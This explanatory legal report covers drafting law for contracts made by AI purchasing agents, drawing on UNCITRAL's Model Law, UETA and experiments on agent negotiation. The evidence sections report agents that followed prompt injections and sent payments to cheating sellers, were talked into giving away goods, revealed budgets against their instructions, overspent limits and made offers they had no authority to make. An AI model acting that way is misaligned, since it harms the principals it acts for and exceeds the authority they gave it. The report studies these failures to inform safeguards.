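# Drafting law for contracts made by advanced AI: how lawyers, engineers and affected parties can write rules that keep up with the technology

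## AI agents that make contracts, and why law changes more slowly than they do

Automated contracting is the forming or performing of a contract through a computer system without a person reviewing each step. It is a good deal older than the current generation of AI. Firms were already sending each other purchase orders computer to computer in the 1990s, and lawyers were already asking what legal effect such orders had. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, lists what came afterwards in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting: web shops, connected devices that reorder their own supplies, shopping bots, programs that trade currency or renewable energy, and chatbots that negotiate. (A model law is a text for legislatures to adopt. It has no force until one of them does.)

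The newest of these systems decide far more than the old ones did. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, so a person can tell it what to buy and let it choose the supplier, the price and the contract's wording. That raises legal questions about whom the contract binds and who pays when it goes wrong. Rules that answer these questions are hard to draft because a statute or a model law takes years to write and the agents change several times a year.

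### Offer, acceptance, authority and remedy

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. It usually starts with an offer, a proposal definite enough that the other side can close the deal just by agreeing to it, such as a proposal to sell a stated number of vials of a drug at a stated price. The other side accepts by agreeing to those terms. A reply that changes the price is generally a new offer. Courts decide whether the acceptance matches the offer mostly by what each side communicated and much less by what it privately meant, which matters a lot when the sender is a machine.

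Authority is the power of one person to bind another. A hospital cannot sign anything itself, so it acts through people, and the law calls such a person an agent and the hospital the principal. A purchasing manager who exceeds the hospital's limit may still bind it if the hospital's own conduct led the supplier to believe that the manager had authority. The word "agent" causes confusion because engineers use it in a different sense, and calling an AI system an agent in that sense does not determine its legal position. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems do not currently count as legal actors with rights and duties of their own.

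A remedy is what a court gives when one side breaks the contract. Usually this is damages, a sum of money that puts the injured side in the position it would be in if the contract had been performed. Sometimes a court orders the other side to perform. Many legal systems also let a party undo an agreement that rested on a serious mistake, on conditions that vary by country.

### What an AI agent does when it contracts

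Someone gives the agent an instruction in ordinary words. The agent is typically a language model with access to tools such as a browser, an email account and a payment system. It breaks the instruction into steps, looks up suppliers, writes to one of them, reads the reply and chooses what to do next. It continues this way until it gives up or sends a message that amounts to an acceptance, after which it may pay. The law must then determine which of the resulting messages were offers and acceptances, and whose they were. Attribution is the rule that determines who is treated as having done what a machine did.

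*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder hands most of the work to AI agents. One agent buys market data. Another negotiates a licence for intellectual property and has the owner sign a non-disclosure agreement. If the data never arrives, the first agent may demand a refund or even try to sue, though Kolt notes that the lawsuit would face considerable legal obstacles. Developers have already built agents for tasks such as household shopping and travel booking.

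A hospital that uses older automation, such as a reorder script, can read the script's rule before switching it on. If the rule is to order 4,000 vials whenever stock falls below 500, the hospital knows every order the script could place. Nobody can read a language model to learn every order it could place, and the same instruction can lead it to act differently on different days. UNCITRAL's guide warns that it may therefore be hard to explain why the system acted as it did, and hard to trace the act back to anyone's will.

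Suppose a hospital tells its purchasing agent, an AI system, to buy 4,000 vials of a drug at about $10 each, or about $40,000 in all. The agent finds a supplier that also uses an AI agent. The two agents exchange messages and agree on 40,000 vials at $12 each, for a total of $480,000. The order is ten times the quantity the hospital asked for, and the bill is about twelve times what it intended to spend. No person on either side reads the messages before the agents close the deal.

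Did the hospital accept anything, given that nobody there wanted 40,000 vials? Did its agent have the power to commit it to $480,000? If the hospital turns the delivery away, does it owe the full price, the supplier's lost profit, or nothing? The extra zero could have come from a glitch in the ordering software, the model's own reasoning, or pressure from the supplier's agent. A rule that treats all three causes alike will probably look unfair in at least one case.

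### AGI, and the words that legal texts use instead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but there is no agreed definition beyond that. OpenAI, as Kolt quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kolt also cites rival definitions. For example, Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* (2024) grades systems by level, whereas OpenAI sets a single threshold, and Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult.

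Definitions of AGI differ because the people writing them must choose whether to count paid work or mental tasks in general, whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert, and how large a share of the tasks is enough. Nothing in the technology dictates these choices, and changing one can move AGI's arrival date by years. Kolt cites a 2026 *Nature* article in which Chen and colleagues argue that AI already has human-level intelligence, as well as works by writers who doubt that AGI is feasible at all.

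A statute that applied "to AGI" would therefore let the parties litigate whether a system was AGI before anyone reached the contract. Most existing texts use "AI agents" or "automated systems" instead. UNCITRAL's Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system "capable of carrying out actions without the necessary review or intervention" of a person, whether or not it works deterministically. That definition is wide enough to include AGI, since an AGI that buys vials is still a computer system acting without review. But it also covers the reorder script, so a drafter who wants to treat that script differently from a system that could out-negotiate any human buyer needs a further test.

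### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written for years about the "pacing problem", which he says arises "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the problem more strongly, as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up.

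Law changes slowly because legislatures deadlock and courts act only after somebody sues, and even then take a long time. Agencies have to take each new rule through so many procedures that they put off revising the old ones, a problem American lawyers call ossification. The result is either an old rule applied to something its drafters never pictured, or no rule. In the US Congress, for example, Senator Ed Markey introduced an AI Civil Rights Act in 2024 and again in December 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, it has stayed in committee without a floor vote.

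If lawmakers write rules sooner, they will know less about the harms they are trying to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described this problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his argument that while a technology is young enough to steer, people know too little about its harms to justify steering it, and by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder because people have built so much around the technology in the meantime. A rule that every large order needs a human signature would upset few businesses while few of them use agents, but nobody could yet say what size of order should count as large. Once thousands of suppliers have rebuilt their ordering around agents, the right threshold will be easier to find, but the same rule will disrupt many working arrangements.

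Making law faster therefore eases the pacing problem but worsens Collingridge's dilemma, because law made early rests on guesses. The guessing is worse than usual with AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes immense uncertainty about future risks and uses, even among the developers.

The record of environmental and safety law suggests that the problem is less severe in practice than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of that record and finds that control usually did catch up where the harm came through a familiar mechanism. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up, and they managed it because the pollutants were well understood whatever the engine. Control has been harder where the technology is diffuse and loosely defined, or where the harm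 depends on how people respond to it. AI contracting seems to present both kinds of problem. An oversized order causes a familiar commercial loss, which courts know how to value. But courts have no body of past cases to consult when thousands of agents bargain with one another, many of them built on the same few models.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that law should not try to keep up with technology, because the general rules of contract, tort and fraud already fit new machines. Dickinson holds that statutes aimed at a particular technology age badly and tend to favour the large companies that help to shape them, and that judges adapting old principles case by case will do better than legislators guessing at the future. The argument is strongest for contract law. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who thought that even Roman contract law would work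 with a little refurbishing. UNCITRAL partly agrees. Its Model Law assumes that existing contract law applies to machines, and UNCITRAL added provisions only where it saw an obstacle or an issue of particular importance.

The weakness of relying on judges is that they make law only from disputes that reach them, and a hospital and a supplier who settle quietly leave no precedent. Until a similar dispute reaches an appeal court, neither side's lawyers can say with much confidence who bears the $480,000, and agents will have closed a very large number of deals by then. The argument for adding no new law fails for this reason, though Dickinson's argument against detailed early statutes holds up fairly well.

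### The gap in dates

UNCITRAL's Model Law shows how long drafting can take. Its ten articles were adopted six years after the first mandate and three years after the Commission put automated contracting on its work programme. In 2018 the Commission told its secretariat to explore the law of the digital economy, after Czechia proposed that it monitor developments in AI and smart contracts (programs that carry out a contract's terms automatically). Automated contracting joined the work programme in 2021. A working group held its first focused discussion in April 2022, had draft principles by that November and revised them twice in 2023. The Commission adopted the Model Law on 11 July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to states on 4 December.

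The Commission's adoption of the automated contracting law does not bind anyone. UNCITRAL's overview of enactments, dated 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026), has no column for the law, which suggests but does not prove that no state had enacted it by then. Earlier texts did spread over time. More than 90 states had enacted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by 2024. In July 2026, two years after finishing the automated contracting law, UNCITRAL decided on future work in several areas, again including automated contracting.

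The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier. By comparison, the UNCITRAL working group took twelve months to get from its first focused discussion to the first revision of its draft principles.

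The comparison supports only the fairly narrow claim that a drafting group's understanding of the technology can go out of date while the group is still meeting. UNCITRAL's own guide shows some sign of this. During the drafting, firms were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and for dealings under frameworks the parties had already agreed. The drafters expected that AI would "eventually" devise negotiation strategies and settle more sophisticated terms. Now that agents can do 41% of freelance projects to a professional standard, it is risky to assume that "eventually" means a long time.

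The two sets of dates do not measure how far law has fallen behind, because they do not overlap and because a freelance project is different from a negotiation. An agent that edits video well may still be a poor buyer. The top score is also a poor guide to the agent that a particular hospital uses, since Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

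A law becomes outdated when an assumption its drafters made stops being true, for instance that a person will have time to look at an unusual order before the goods ship. A rising score does not by itself make a rule worse. The Model Law's definition of an automated system, for example, fits an agent that scores 41% as well as one that scores 2.5%. Some of the three years also went on getting states to agree, and better engineering would not have shortened that part.

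### The kinds of legal instrument

Lawmakers can choose among instruments that differ a great deal in speed and force. The speeds below are rough, and each has exceptions.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Typical speed | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Usually years; sometimes weeks in an emergency | Binds everyone within its scope |
| Regulation | An executive body, under power from a statute | Many months to several years | Binds like a statute, within the limits that the statute sets |
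| Technical standard | Usually a standards body | Often two or more years | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Code of practice | A regulator, an industry or both | Months to a year or so | Voluntary, though following it can help to show that a firm has met a legal duty |
| Model law | An expert or intergovernmental body | Years to write, then more years in each legislature | None until a legislature enacts it |
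| Contract term | The parties | Hours to weeks | Binds the parties only |

Lawyers call codes, voluntary standards and similar guidance "soft law", and statutes and regulations "hard law". The Federation of American Scientists compares soft law to sandcastles, which are quick to build but do not last, and hard law to skyscrapers, which last but are expensive to alter. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, defends soft law for AI as the least bad option, as Churchill defended democracy. Dickinson warns that when agencies govern by guidance documents because formal rulemaking has become too laborious, the public finds it harder to see what they are doing and to hold them to account.

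The instruments can also be combined. A statute can state a duty in general terms and leave the detail to a regulation or standard, which regulators or standards bodies can revise without going back to the legislature.

The hospital's quickest protection is a contract term. It could agree with its regular suppliers this week that any order above a set sum needs a named person's approval. In its guide, UNCITRAL expects parties to regulate their automated dealings through framework contracts and platform rules of this kind. The term would not bind a supplier that never signed it, or protect another hospital whose lawyers had not thought of it. A statute could cover both, but its drafters would have to set the sum, or say who sets it, years before most of the orders it governs are placed.

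## Establishing how AI agents behave when they negotiate and buy

Whoever sets that sum has to know how often purchasing agents overspend, by how much, and whether next year's agents will still do it. A drafting group can get those facts only from engineers and experimenters. Most of the careful experiments date from 2025, and their numbers are out of date because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. The methods are still good, and some of the failures are also documented in evidence from 2026, much of it from a San Francisco shop that an AI agent has run since April.

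### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched a directory of restaurants or contractors, asked the businesses' agents questions, received order proposals and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

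The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility, U = V × F − P. V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, which they set at twice the average price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. Suppose a customer wants a meal at a restaurant with live music, and the average price is $10. Buying that meal for $10 scores $20 − $10 = $10, while buying the same meal for $10 at a restaurant without music scores −$10. A hospital that received the wrong drug would judge the purchase in much the same way.

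When a search gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best total the market allowed. But every model strongly favoured whichever business answered first. Agents paid for the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely for the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in their mildest case. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

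Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut the customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that with more options, the agents receive more poor proposals early on and accept one of them.

Contract law does not usually release buyers from a contract because they failed to shop around. The main legal question is therefore whether the firm that supplied the agent owed the buyer a comparison of offers. A public hospital may also face the question of whether it broke the law itself, since many countries require public bodies to compare bids.

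It is unclear whether better models have stopped favoring the first proposal they receive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the newest models in the Microsoft test, and in some conditions it took the first proposal every time. More recent evidence is indirect. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial with real goods, a buyer's agent bargained a seller's agent down from $75 to $65 for a broken folding bike. This shows that agents can haggle, but nobody in the trial measured whether the order of offers mattered. The design of the marketplace may matter more than the model. The leading models in the Microsoft test chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a search list, so a platform that held proposals until a deadline and then showed them together might remove most of the bias.

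### Giving way to manipulation

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some put fake awards or invented reviews in their descriptions, and some spread scare stories about competitors. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction from the system's operator so that the model follows it instead of its user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did badly, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. These results suggest that better models would solve the problem of manipulation.

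In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had a Claude model run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods. Anthropic reported that the agent also sold metal cubes below cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

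Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The new setup showed the agent what each item had cost and instructed it to check prices and delivery times before quoting. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Staff could still fool the agent. One employee convinced it, with no evidence, of a result in a naming vote, and it ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the real chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the system into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

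Sonnet 4.5 appears in both the good result and the bad one. The most likely explanation is that the simulated businesses posted fixed text, while Anthropic's staff had months to try new tricks. Anthropic does not report which model was running during each episode, and it had added no new defences against manipulation. A resistance score covers only the attacks in the test. Newer models do seem to resist stock tricks much better, but that is weak evidence that they would resist a supplier who stands to gain $480,000 and can keep trying.

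Fraud law developed to deal with people deceiving other people. Drafters have to decide whether a business deceives a user when it plants text disguised as a system instruction for the user's AI agent to read, even though that text would not fool a human buyer.

The agent in the shop was also ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In another episode, it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. Drafters have to ask who is responsible for an unlawful contract that no person chose to make, and whether someone who receives an unauthorised offer can rely on it.

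### Spending too much

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements of overspending. A buyer's agent with a budget haggled for up to 30 rounds with a seller's agent that knew the wholesale cost. The products were real electronics, vehicles and homes. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, on 50 products and at five budget levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below wholesale. If every pairing ran in full, there were about 20,000 negotiations.

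Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.76%, and the much older GPT-3.5 did so at 6.25%. The other seven models stayed below 5%. Better models generally overspend less, but not always. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, yet it exceeded its budget more often (2.73%) than the far weaker GPT-4o-mini (0.36%). Bargaining skill evidently doesn't ensure that a model stays within budget, so a drafting group should measure both.

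No model exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price, but several paid more than the retail price when given the highest budget. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, against its instructions. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less hard, and average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets.

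Drafters may be attracted to a rule that requires a buyer's agent to disclose its authority to the seller. A supplier would like to know whether the hospital's agent has authority to spend $480,000, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that some protocols can show a seller how far an agent's authority goes. But if the disclosure includes the spending limit, the seller's agent may raise its price to that limit. A protocol that answers only yes or no to a particular order would probably reveal less.

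When an agent exceeds its limit, the legal question is whether it still had authority to bind the user to the order. Ordinary software can prevent many of these cases, because a payment system can refuse any sum above a cap regardless of what the model does. Bad orders below the cap are harder to prevent, and they were still happening in 2026.

### Andon Market and the limits of a real deployment

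Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a three-year lease and a corporate credit card, and told it to make a profit. Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and vendor relationships, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The store's real contracts with outsiders included consignment deals with local artists within the first two weeks, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own name.

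KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna placed large unnecessary orders early on, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) gives candles as an example. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) relays an account that the agent at Andon Labs' café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. None of these reports mentions a broken spending limit. Unnecessary orders within the limit raise no question of authority, and the shop must pay for its poor bargain. The hospital's order for 40,000 vials is worse because it exceeds the authorized quantity as well as the authorized spending.

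By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. On its own, this drop is weak evidence about AI, because many new boutiques lose money under human managers and Andon Labs has no comparable shop run by a human.

It is also unclear how much Luna decides alone. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says its businesses have no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), but one clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store". *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that humans reviewed and carried out the decision. To meet UNCITRAL's definition of an automated system, a system must be able to act without human review. Drafters therefore need to know how often people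 step in, for purchases as well as dismissals, but the press coverage gives no count.

A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2 by December. Anthropic released that model in November, seven months after the shop opened. So the model has changed at least once while the name, lease and shop stayed the same. A supplier who learned in April how Luna bargains is now dealing with a different model.

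### When one side has the stronger model

Zhu and colleagues compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, with negotiations in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers using a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers using one received 7% to 14% less.

*Project Deal* tested the same thing with real people and their belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week with no human intervention. Anthropic ran four parallel markets. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged goods for real in only one market, an all-Opus one, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

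For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The stronger model's advantage was therefore about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. Participants did not notice the difference, rating Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The sample is small. The participants were also colleagues trading in good humour, and the gaps might well be larger among strangers.

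Better models will not necessarily shrink this failure, because it depends on how far apart the two sides' models are, and that gap stays if both improve equally. A court is also unlikely to set a contract aside as unfair over an overcharge of an eighth. Remedies that depend on a complaint will do little for people who do not know they have lost anything, so drafters have some reason to consider a duty to disclose which model a customer is getting.

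Part of the difference could come from how people instruct their agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) isolated that effect by running every agent in a competition on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote the instructions, and the agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals. In completed deals, though, they took a smaller share of the value, and dominant agents took a larger one.

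Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions, after allowing for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. This is compatible with Vaccaro's finding, because an effect that shows up in 120,000 negotiations could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people, and Vaccaro's entrants could refine their wording in practice rounds. The question matters to drafters because it affects whom a disappointed user can blame. Users are partly responsible for their own bad deals if the outcome depends on their wording, but if it depends on the model, the complaint lies against whoever chose or supplied it. *Project Deal* suggests that the model matters more, but its evidence covers only one company's products.

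### Why a rule about one model's faults ages badly

If drafters had responded to the budget figures in 2025 with a rule that every purchasing agent must pass a test of refusing offers above its limit, the rule might soon have been out of date. UNCITRAL took about three years to write its text, and after that long nearly every agent on sale might pass, so the test would cost money and screen out almost none. It could even do harm if the seller of an agent that ordered ten times too many vials cited the agent's certificate as proof of care.

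Fixing one fault can also expose another. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament of negotiating software from November. One agent had learned by trial and error in one-to-one negotiations, and its rate of successful matches collapsed once rivals competed for the same scarce demand. A second version trained against rivals and avoided the collapse, but it failed because its inputs in use differed from those in training. A rule requiring training against rivals would have fixed the first agent's fault but not the second's.

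Drafters could make the opposite mistake and drop a safeguard because the best model no longer needs it. Weak models stay in use because they are cheap, and a hospital may well be using one. A rule about the outcome, such as who pays when an order exceeds the authorised sum, applies to weak and strong models alike and does not depend on why the agent went wrong. Measurements help drafters choose the thresholds and see which safeguards are still worthwhile.

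### What to measure, and how often

A drafting group could commission its evidence as follows. The intervals and numbers are judgements, and a group with more money should test more.

1. **Choose realistic orders.** Take several hundred past purchases from the sector, with the right product, quantity and price limit for each. Add a few real purchases with a hard cap on the money, since simulated sellers never deliver 120 eggs.
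2. **Test at least three models.** Include the strongest on sale, the one that buyers in the sector use most, and a cheap one. Test each as sold and again without its confirmation prompts and purchase limits, to learn whether the model or the safeguard is doing the work.
3. **Count failures and their cost.** Record how often orders exceed the limit, and the average and worst excess. Do the same for wrong quantities, better offers that arrived too late, false statements to the other side and unlawful terms. Keep logs that show when a person stepped in.
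4. **Pair strong models with weak ones in both roles.** Report the price difference for the same item, and run part of the test with several rival buyers and sellers.
5. **Pay people to attack the agents.** A fixed set of tricks allows comparison over time. A separate team should have several weeks to invent new ones.
6. **Run enough trials for rare errors.** If an agent makes no oversized order in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred clean trials rule out only rates above roughly 1%, and a hospital that places thousands of orders a year needs a better guarantee than that.
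7. **Repeat every six months, and whenever a widely used agent changes its model.** Keep some of the orders secret and unchanged so that the results stay comparable. Run the whole set once more just before the group settles its text, with testers who do not work for the developers.

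## Finding what existing contract law already settles

If tests show that purchasing agents sometimes order ten times too much, a drafting group needs to know what a court would do about such an order today. The United States has had statutes on contracts made by machines since 1999, and UNCITRAL's Model Law covers many of the same questions in more detail. Under both, two machines can make a contract that binds the people who use them, but both give much less detail on when a user can get out of such a contract.

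### Running one dispute twice

A simple way to look for gaps is to analyze the same dispute twice, first with a human purchasing clerk and then with an AI agent. Each time, the lawyers in the group work through the questions a court would face: whether the messages formed a contract, who the parties are, what the terms are, whether either side can escape the contract, and who pays. If a question has the same answer for the same reasons in both versions, the group should leave the rule that settles it alone.

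Existing law leaves a gap when a rule depends on a fact that is missing once a machine makes the contract. Rules on mistake, for example, often depend on what the other side knew. If a supplier's AI agent handled the whole sale, perhaps nobody at the supplier knew anything about it.

Sometimes the old rule works and the group just dislikes the result. It may think hospitals should not pay for the errors of software they cannot inspect. That could be a good reason to change the law, but the change would be a decision about who should bear a loss, and the group should argue for it openly instead of claiming that the law has a gap.

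### The American statutes

In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for American states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, or UETA. Its drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic business, such as the 2,500 or more state laws on keeping cancelled paper cheques, but deliberately left the ordinary rules of contract alone. The Future of Privacy Forum counts 49 states that have adopted UETA, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception.

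UETA calls a machine that makes contracts an "electronic agent". The term covers any program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to messages, without a person reviewing what it does. The drafters had in mind systems such as a bookseller's website and a carmaker's computer that orders parts. But they also foresaw that AI might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and their official comments leave courts free to read the definition to include such agents. The definition very probably covers the hospital's purchasing agent.

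Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. According to the drafters' comments, the intention that contract law normally requires comes from programming and using the machine. The Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction* adopts this rule for two agents word for word.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comments, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order when it receives certain stock figures, which is roughly what the hospital's old reorder script did.

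Section 10, on errors, is narrower than it first looks. It covers changes and errors that occur when one party transmits a message to another, and it contains two special rules:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can escape the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.
- If an individual makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it, the individual can undo the transaction. The individual must give prompt notice, take reasonable steps to return whatever arrived, and not have benefited from it.

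Errors that section 10 doesn't cover are governed by the general law of mistake or the parties' contract. Under the comments, the same is true of an electronic agent's own errors, unless an agreed procedure should have caught them. The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 more broadly, as letting individuals avoid purchases by their agents whenever they had no chance to correct an error. That reading would help users, but the text and comments don't support it when a user's own agent made the error.

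American courts are fairly strict about letting a party out of a contract because of a one-sided mistake. The mistake must be serious, and the mistaken party must not have taken the risk of it. Also, either the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. Under it, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act leaves attribution to other law. E-SIGN matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA.

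E-SIGN also limits how far a state can change UETA. *UETA Project* (2000), a report prepared in New Jersey, explains that a state must enact the official version to satisfy E-SIGN's section 102(a), though it may add amendments consistent with both laws. A state that wants a special rule for AI errors should therefore check whether its UETA would still satisfy section 102(a) with that rule added. Changing its general law of mistake would probably be safer, because E-SIGN mostly concerns electronic form.

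### Articles 5 to 7 of the Model Law

Section 14 of UETA draws partly on UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, and the 2024 Model Law grew out of the same text. This shared source helps explain why UETA and the 2024 Model Law often agree.

Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract on the sole ground that no person reviewed the steps that formed it. The words "sole ground" leave every other objection available. A ban on onion futures, for instance, applies whether a person or a machine agreed to the deal. Article 5 also protects single acts, such as a system's rejection of an insurance claim. States can leave out one paragraph, shown in square brackets, on contracts that a machine performs but did not necessarily form. Some delegations thought it useful for smart contracts, but others worried that it might imply such contracts had been invalid before.

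Suppose the hospital and supplier write their price formula as code, which takes each day's price from a market index and adds 5%. Under article 6, a court could not reject the contract merely because its terms are in code or because the price changes. But article 6 doesn't cover how to interpret the code, or which version prevails if the code and an English summary conflict. Each country's law of evidence and interpretation still governs those questions.

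Under article 7, attribution between the parties follows any procedure they have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL lists factors that may identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The kind of contract and the customs of the trade may also matter. A hospital that rents its agent from a software company is almost certainly the user, since it set the agent to work and receives the drugs. The user would be less obvious if a purchasing consortium ran one agent for twenty hospitals and set all its limits.

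An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability, so deciding that the order was the hospital's doesn't settle what the hospital owes. The Model Law also does not affect any claim the hospital may have against the company that built or hosts its agent.

### Article 8 and unexpected actions

The Model Law's starting point is that people who use automated systems in business bear the risk of what those systems do. Article 8 is a limited exception. The other side may not rely on a system's action if two conditions are both met:

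1. The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

Article 8 applies when an AI system works as designed but still produces something strange. It also applies to programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. The parties can agree to exclude it, and a supplier that writes the standard terms may well do so.

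UNCITRAL put the whole article in square brackets, so a state can enact the Model Law without its only rule for cases like the hospital's. Many of the drafters thought existing law could already deal with unexpected results, and that a special rule might interfere with domestic law. Others thought some countries would find the rule useful.

A state that wants article 8 should probably add a deadline for objecting, because the text contains none. The article restricts only the other side, so a hospital that discovered the order could in principle wait to see what happened to the price. If the price doubled, the hospital would insist on all 40,000 vials, and if the price fell, it would invoke article 8. Good faith and other rules might stop this, but a duty of prompt notice, like the one in UETA's section 10, would be simpler.

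UNCITRAL explains that article 8 can defeat either the whole contract or particular terms. That leaves open whether the hospital, if it cannot be held to 40,000 vials, still has a contract for the 4,000 it wanted. The supplier never offered 4,000 at $12 and might have asked for a higher price on a smaller order. The safer reading is that the whole order fails and the parties negotiate again, but a drafting group should state this explicitly.

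### What UNCITRAL left out, and who has enacted the text

UNCITRAL considered a duty to disclose information about automated systems but decided against it. Article 9 instead preserves disclosure duties imposed by other laws, and article 2 preserves consumer law, data protection law and rules on the use of AI. Under article 10, a party cannot excuse a breach of the law merely because a machine did it, unless another law allows that excuse.

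UNCITRAL's status table has no column for the Model Law, so any enactment has to be found elsewhere. The recent statute closest to the Model Law is *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which the Parliament of Mauritius passed in May 2026. It protects contracts between two automated systems in much the same way as article 5, but it uses the term "automated message system", from a 2005 UN convention, and adds no counterpart to article 7 or 8. The new sections take effect on dates to be fixed by proclamation.

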